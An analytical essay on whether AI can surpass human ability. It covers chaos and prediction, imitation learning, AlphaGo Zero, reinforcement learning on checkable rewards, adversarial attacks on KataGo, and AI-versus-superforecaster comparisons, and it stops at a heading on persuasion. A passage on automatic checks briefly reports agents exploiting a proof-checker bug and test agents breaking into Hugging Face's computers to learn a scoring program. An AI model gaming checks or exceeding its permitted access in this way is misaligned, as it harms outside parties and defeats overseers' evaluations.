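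The two-week limit has therefore not been refuted so far, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, even a superintelligence with much better instruments could extend today's detailed forecasts by only about four or five days.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, and that this would make people harder to manipulate. Their evidence concerns single neurons, small networks and sense organs, and they say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Besides, influencing people does not always require exact predictions, since an advertiser can raise sales without knowing which customers will respond.

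### Steering without foresight

A system that nobody can predict may still be easy to control. Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the round posts. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back. He concludes that chaos still limits their skill, because a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several readers reject this inference. One quotes a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

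The logistic map shows why control can be much easier than prediction. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Near that point, each step roughly doubles the distance from it. Someone who can measure x to within 0.001 but can only watch will lose track of it after about ten steps. If they can also push x back towards 0.75 after every step, the remaining error is at most 0.001 each time and grows to about 0.002 before the next push, so they can keep x near 0.75 indefinitely.

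Another participant in the discussion says that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. In experimental fusion reactors, for example, very fast controllers hold in place an extremely hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Similarly, *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* mentions that rapid vibration can keep a pendulum standing upright. The post adds that if unpredictable systems made planning useless, as the argument from chaos implies, people could not plan either. To show that superintelligence is impossible, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding.

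Control has limits as well. The participant who describes the fusion reactors argues that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap must be able to prevent one. That may be true, but choosing the right flap weeks ahead would require a forecast that chaos rules out. By the time the hurricane is visible, moving it takes far more force. Correcting mistakes through feedback also takes repeated chances, which a farmer who has to choose one crop for the year does not have. Genewein and colleagues treat imprecise measurement as a limit on both prediction and control.

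In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one participant says that people would ask a superintelligence for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. The participant also thinks that whether a superintelligence would be omniscient is a separate question from whether it could be much more capable than people. For example, a city can build a flood barrier without knowing when the next flood will come, and a better engineer can design a better barrier.

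## Whether systems trained on human work can go beyond it

Most AI systems today learn engineering, and nearly everything else, from what people have written. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next word in human texts. If the text is a chess game between beginners, the best prediction is often a beginner's mistake, so a perfect predictor would play like a beginner. A system trained only to imitate people may therefore stop at their level.

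*GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Scientists who write up an experiment read the result off their instruments, but a model that has to predict the result must know something about nature. Anyone with a calculator can write down the product of two large primes followed by the primes themselves, but a model that sees only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next. So the training goal does not limit a model to human ability. But training may fall far short of that goal. For example, nobody knows a feasible way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer.

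### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also beat the people it imitates if their mistakes cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this by training small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess, using players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. (New players on Lichess start at 1500.) The training data contained each game only as text, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

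The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

The models outperformed the players they learned from only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model play its most probable move nearly every time. If a model instead picks moves in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's result.

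Suppose that in some position every player plays the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move plays the best move every time.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its players' moves varied less. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but it cannot supply an idea that all the players lack. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

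### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and describe two other ways a model can outperform each of its sources. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about them. They trained GPT-2, an old language model, on paragraphs the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

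People often share a misconception, and then the majority is wrong. A model trained on their writing can still do well by "skill selection" if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the model can beat both only if, on average, the expert who writes more about a question also answers it better.

In "skill generalization", the third way Abreu and colleagues describe, a model produces answers that none of its sources had. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the company is based, a model trained on both might work out where the founder's company is. Abreu and colleagues report that all three effects need a sufficiently varied group of experts.

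Such combinations can be real discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers that hardly referred to each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea.

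At best, voting and selection let a model answer every question as well as the people who know most about it, which would already make it an expert in every subject. Combining known facts can take a model further, but it is hard to say how much further, because people have explored only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

### Learning without human examples

A system that does not learn from people has no human ceiling to begin with. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. A year later Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and had no information about Go except the rules. It learned by self-play, in a loop of four steps:

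1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times. At every point it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions this move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the program has already tried it.
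3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to make (z − v)² − Σ π log p as small as possible, where π is how often the search chose each move. This brings v closer to the real result and p closer to the choices of the search. The loop then starts again with the better network.

The loop works because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would pick alone, which gives the network a better player to learn from as it improves. In the final version, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

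AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but also learned from human games, 89 games to 11. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of the program that also learned chess and shogi.

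The most direct test of the imitation ceiling came from the Go study, in which Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and at first also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later preferred new variations to some of them. It was late to master "ladders", a way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn about them early. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

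Go and chess suit this method unusually well. The program can simulate the game perfectly, easily play it millions of times, and always determine who won. Medical researchers, by contrast, have no simulator that correctly shows whether a new drug is safe.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people did not have. If AlphaZero had only calculated faster than people, a chess champion could have learned little from it except individual moves. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for directions along which AlphaZero's preferred line of play scored higher than the lines it rejected. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

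Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together the four players found the right move in about 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. No untaught group solved the same puzzles for comparison, and the second set may have been easier, so the study is weak evidence of how much they learned.

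In one position, a grandmaster would have moved the bishop directly to a particular square. AlphaZero first moved it forward to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat to that square afterward. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which later made it possible to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". In other positions, AlphaZero ignored common rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early. Schut and colleagues suggest that it uses such ideas more flexibly because it never learned these rules.

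Much of this combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, but the combinations did not come from any human source. The study is also relevant to Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that has an explanation, because the grandmasters could follow plans they had not found themselves. However, the researchers had removed concepts that were hard to teach, so the results cannot show whether people could learn every concept AlphaZero uses.

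### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Language models are now trained with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give a model problems in mathematics or programming, let it write many solutions, and use a program to check them. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. As in self-play, the reward depends on success, in this case a correct answer, so the model no longer has to match what a person would write.

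In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They gave the trained models and the "base" models they were trained from up to k attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem on a fraction q of attempts has probability 1 − (1 − q)^k of solving it within k attempts.

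Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the successful answers to the hardest solvable questions in one set and found that the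 base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They concluded that current training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning.

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed to solve in any number of attempts. In parts of mathematics, though, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability,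 provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This improved results for three families of models, both with one attempt and with 256. But the teacher may have supplied the new reasoning, as in distillation, and the most advanced model has no stronger model to learn from.

Even if training only makes existing reasoning more likely, it can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the whole proof once in 10^20 attempts, or in practice never. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model finds the proof about 12% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's random first network could have played any of its later games by chance, but a particular game of 200 moves would have come up about once in 10^480 tries. Yue and colleagues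 acknowledge that enough random attempts would solve anything, which is why they limited the number. Their result holds for the problems and fairly small models they tested, and gives little reason to expect a ceiling on longer work.

Developers can also train a model on its own output. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that doing this naively makes performance level off or decline. They think it can work if the model first uses computing power to improve its answers, as AlphaZero uses search to improve its moves.

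### The abstraction barrier

All these methods may still leave a system with the concepts people gave it. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People drew concepts such as force from experience and spent centuries testing and improving them, while a language model gets them ready-made, in words. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because something that has experiences must first connect symbols to physical reality. If he is right, a model might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

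Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model trained only on work from before Newton probably could not discover general relativity, but people could not have done so from that work either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's *Principia* and general relativity, and in that time thousands of scientists made observations that reasoning alone could not have replaced. A fairer test would be whether the model could discover Newton's laws, since Newton did. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which an AI system would have to find general relativity with the information Einstein had in the early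 1900s. He said in 2025 that no system could do this yet.

AlphaZero looks like a counterexample to Lerchner, since it formed useful ideas that grandmasters lacked, yet few people would say that it has experiences. Lerchner could answer that chess is already made of symbols, because people had decided what counts as a piece, a square and a win before AlphaZero began. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a machine learned from cameras and laboratory instruments and produced a concept that improved physics, a defender could say that the people who built the instruments had supplied the link to reality.

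The practical version of the hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on text are poor at forming new concepts from raw observations, and that better training on such observations might or might not fix this. This version does not depend on what experience is. Genewein and colleagues add that new scientific concepts would still have to wait for experiments, and that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single system got past the barrier.

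### Models trained on old texts

Nobody can run the thought experiment as described, because far too little text from before Newton survives. But researchers have trained small models on text from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used GPT-1914, a model trained on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on more than 500 times as much text. GPT-1914 imitated the period's style much better than a modern model did, but it wrote less coherently. When it continued a passage on photography, it gave confident instructions about gelatine plates and exposure times.

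*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models by how many bits they use to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits means better prediction.

| Model | Last year of training text | Before that year | After that year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
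| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

All the models predict later text worse, as one would expect if their training data contain little about what came after. The figures do not separate new science from new names, events and habits of writing. They also do not show whether a model could make a later discovery given the right observations, which is what Hassabis's test requires. A failure by one of these models would prove little anyway, because they are much weaker than current systems even on subjects their training covers.

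### Mathematics in 2026

Open mathematical problems are a better test of current systems, because no training text contains an answer that nobody has found. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set when Epoch ran it with a fixed budget. The same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose answers the setters know, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

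Open problems are harder, since mathematicians have tried some of them and failed, so the difference is not clear evidence that systems are limited to what people already know. Most mathematicians would solve none of the 68 on a small budget. If the two solutions were really new, they show that systems can sometimes go beyond existing knowledge. This needs checking, because a problem thought to be open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions in the published literature.

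OpenAI has made much larger claims for a model it has not released. In September 2026 it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a proof that "finite-time blowup", where a smooth flow develops infinite values after a limited time, occurs in the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. They mention it only in passing and report no independent check.

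In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). A Lean proof almost rules out a faulty step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to read them all.

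It is harder to judge whether any of these results needed a new concept. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's division of creativity into three levels. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing way of thinking, such as an unexpected move in Go. Transformative creativity changes the way of thinking itself, as relativity did. Genewein and colleagues say that AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, arguably belong mainly to the first two levels.

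The public evidence from 2026 fits this view. People had posed the problems and defined the terms in which the answers had to be written. Mathematicians published simpler disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first, so the ideas were within their reach once they knew that the hypothesis was false. Still, a proof that answers an old question can introduce a new concept, and experts may take years to notice which ideas in hundreds of manuscripts are useful elsewhere. Most human mathematics also belongs to Boden's first two levels. A machine that did such work far better than any university would meet most definitions of superintelligence, even if it never produced anything like relativity.

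### The disputed enzyme discovery

It can be hard even to establish what an AI system contributed to a scientific discovery. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026) that Anthropic credited its model with helping to find a previously unknown enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a Copenhagen research group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

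If the group's account is right, the enzyme system may be an important discovery and still be poor evidence that AI can go beyond human work. Settling such a case would require a record of everything the model had seen, from its training and its users, and of what it added, because originality, unlike the correctness of a mathematical proof, depends on where the idea came from.

### Feedback beyond the human level

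Self-play and verifiable rewards work because something other than human opinion decides whether the system succeeded. Developers have no such check for most tasks. A person can say which of two business plans looks better, but a system trained on such judgements learns to produce plans that look good to people. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of reliable feedback above the human level "the evaluation problem" and warn that it could slow progress or make systems worse.

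Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly, and a human checker is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers. For every 10,000 answers, the checker rejects 95 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 right ones. About 84% of the rejected answers are therefore correct, so training the model to avoid them could make it worse.

A learner can do better than its teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its teacher but below what it could do with correct labels. The experiment suggests that people could train systems somewhat better than themselves, but that poor feedback would keep those systems from reaching their full ability.

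Automatic checks have the opposite weakness, because a capable system may find a way to pass them without doing the task, as the agents that exploited a bug in a proof checker did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

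Genewein and colleagues suggest several kinds of test that do not need human answers. AI systems could compete against one another, as chess programs do, or one system could set problems for another to solve. A competition shows which system is better at the contest, but not whether the skill is useful elsewhere. Developers could also judge systems by their contributions to science. Such contributions would be hard to fake over the long run, but feedback on them is rare and slow. Testing a system's proposal for slowing ageing, for example, might take decades.

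## How far machines have exceeded people in games, forecasting and persuasion

Some tasks give much quicker feedback than research on ageing. A chess game ends within hours, and a forecast about next month's election can be checked within weeks. Researchers have compared machines with the best people at such tasks many times, and for a few games they also know what perfect play would achieve. These comparisons come closest to measuring directly how much room there is above the best human performance.

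### Chess engines

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, has a rating of about 2,840 and reached 2,882 in 2014. Stockfish, usually the strongest program, has about 3,650 on a list that the volunteer group CCRL compiles from games between programs. If d is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected score per game, with half a point for a draw, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

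For a difference of 810 points this gives 0.99. In a hundred games, Carlsen could expect about one point, for example from two draws.

Carlsen's and Stockfish's ratings are not on exactly the same scale, because ratings only compare players who meet one another or share opponents. Carlsen's rating comes from tournaments between people, and Stockfish's from games between programs. If CCRL added 200 points to every program's rating, its predictions for their games would stay the same, so those games cannot establish how far the programs' ratings should be above human ratings. The true gap could easily be a hundred points larger or smaller than the difference between the two ratings.

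Chess programs are clearly better than the best human players. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to the program Deep Fritz in 2006 by four points to two. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. More recently, versions of the program Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

The blog essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* points out that chess programs are not as far ahead of people as computers are at multiplication, where they do a human lifetime's work in a second. It explains that although no brain is good at exploring thousands of lines of play, chess also depends on judging complex patterns, which some brains do well.

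Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Programmers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, but the full game is far too large for this method. In one of the solved positions, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force a win against the best defence.

Most experts expect perfect play by both sides in chess to end in a draw. Top programs already draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments make them start from lopsided openings. If Stockfish drew 95% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would score 47.5%, and the perfect player's rating would be only 17 points higher. Chess left a great deal of room to improve on human play, but machines may have used up most of it, at least as measured by ratings.

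### Games with a known ceiling

The limit of skill in checkers (English draughts) is known. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and a program that uses their proof cannot lose. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but they did not have to examine them all. They worked backwards from the end of the game through every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until the two calculations met.

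Marion Tinsley, the best human player, was already close to this ceiling. He lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years of competition. In 1992 he won a match against Chinook, a program by Schaeffer's group, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. No machine, however intelligent, could have beaten Tinsley regularly, because he made so few mistakes.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues in Alberta very nearly solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, played against itself and repeatedly shifted towards actions that would have done better. This took about 900 years of processor time. Even an opponent who knew the resulting strategy completely could win on average only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of two compulsory bets) per hand. A person playing against it twelve hours a day for seventy years could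 not reliably tell it from a perfect strategy.

A strategy that guarantees at least an even result on average may win less often than one that exploits an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even on average against anyone, including someone who always chooses rock. A player who noticed that habit would win every time by choosing paper. So even in a solved game, a machine could get better at exploiting weak opponents.

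### How amateurs can beat a superhuman Go program

Go programs surpassed the best human players soon after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. In January 2018 Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art even though he started with a two-stone advantage. KataGo, a free, downloadable program, is also far stronger than professionals in normal games.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play Go against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that should have made KataGo superhuman, yet the program loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo build a large ring around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not seem to detect the danger until it is too late, although a human player would see it coming. Even when KataGo searched about ten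 million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the games.

People can copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. One trained KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and the other replaced its neural network with one of a different design. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three versions in 91%, 81% and 78% of games. Most of these attackers also used ring-shaped groups.

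Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends on whether it is judged by its average performance or its worst. It beats every professional who plays normally, but someone who knows its weakness can beat it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of uneven ability strange. The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion to find the champion's weaknesses, and a human champion also learns from the first few defeats.

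### The time taken to cross the human range

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have suggested that the difference between a dull person and Einstein is small on a scale that includes all possible minds, so machines might pass through the human range quickly. The research group AI Impacts collected dates that can help test this. It estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, and Go programs more than 30. It estimates that image classifiers took only about three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

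The dates are rough because they depend on what level of play counts as beginner and on how many people were working on the problem. They still make it hard to argue that the human range is always narrow, since chess programs took half a century of faster computers and better programming to cross it. Those programs have gained hundreds of rating points since Kramnik's defeat, which would be unexpected if the best human players had been near a limit.

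### Two predictions from 2025

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use forecasting and persuasion as their two examples of tasks unlike chess. They argue that much of the error in such tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expect this to apply particularly to teams of humans, and especially to those using simple automated tools.

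Neither prediction has a date, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not give a number for "meaningfully". They admit that the predictions need some care to make precise. For example, it is unclear how much allowance to make for known but minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

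### Why small differences in forecasting scores matter

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, the expected score is

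p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

where p is the true probability and f is the forecast. The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the part that a better forecaster could remove.

An error of ten percentage points therefore worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while luck can change the score on a single question by 0.4. It would take about 340 such questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to be twice the typical error from chance. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system whose live test had only 64 questions, which its developers admitted was too few to tell it apart from the market. The system also scored 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the best human forecasters, but a system may come across the answer to a past question while searching for information.

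How much forecast error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may look like a toss-up to someone who reads one newspaper and nearly certain to someone who has read every local poll. If a machine reads more than any team of people, it could reduce error that looks irreducible to them. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the relevant information people have written down.

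### AI systems and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

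When ForecastBench began in 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat every language model. By July 2026 several systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

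Some of the questions come from statistical series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar sites. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the statistical questions by May, and 17 entries were ahead of them in the preliminary July rankings. The institute thinks these questions suit language models because looking up a lot of data helps in answering them. Market questions more often require judgement about unusual events, but in July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those too. The institute nevertheless says its results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for the machines.

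Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on later questions, and it agrees that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also warns against early rankings. Four DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one was still there in April, after more questions had been settled. On market questions that spring, the superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best AI system had 0.059.

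The market questions are also flawed because forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone had improved on that price. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had taken the test. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price and none had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that copied the price would therefore rank very high, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast without a crowd to copy.

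### The Metaculus contests

Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. According to Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat systems from four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

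The people in the Cup were not necessarily the best available, and its questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The forecaster now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board.

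Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
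| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but the lead was far too small to be statistically significant. Four professionals individually did better than every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds as worded. Metaculus's professionals are trained people working as a team, and AI has not outperformed them at all. The Cup does not refute the prediction either, because its entrants were a mixed field. These contests also covered more than geopolitics. But the prediction has no end date, and the AI team made up nearly all of a 20-point deficit in about a year.

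Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that AI systems will level off at or slightly above the human level if people are already near a limit on how predictable world events are, and will otherwise keep improving until they are far ahead. The change between the last two seasons in the table was too small to show which is happening.

Trading results are weak evidence that there is some room to improve on market prices. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on Kalshi, a prediction market, by betting against prices its AI had flagged as wrong. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. But in any market with many traders, some of the biggest winners will have been lucky.

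AI systems also seem weaker at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which matter more to anyone choosing a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Researchers who spoke to the blog thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but had no recent measurement.

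### Persuading people by text

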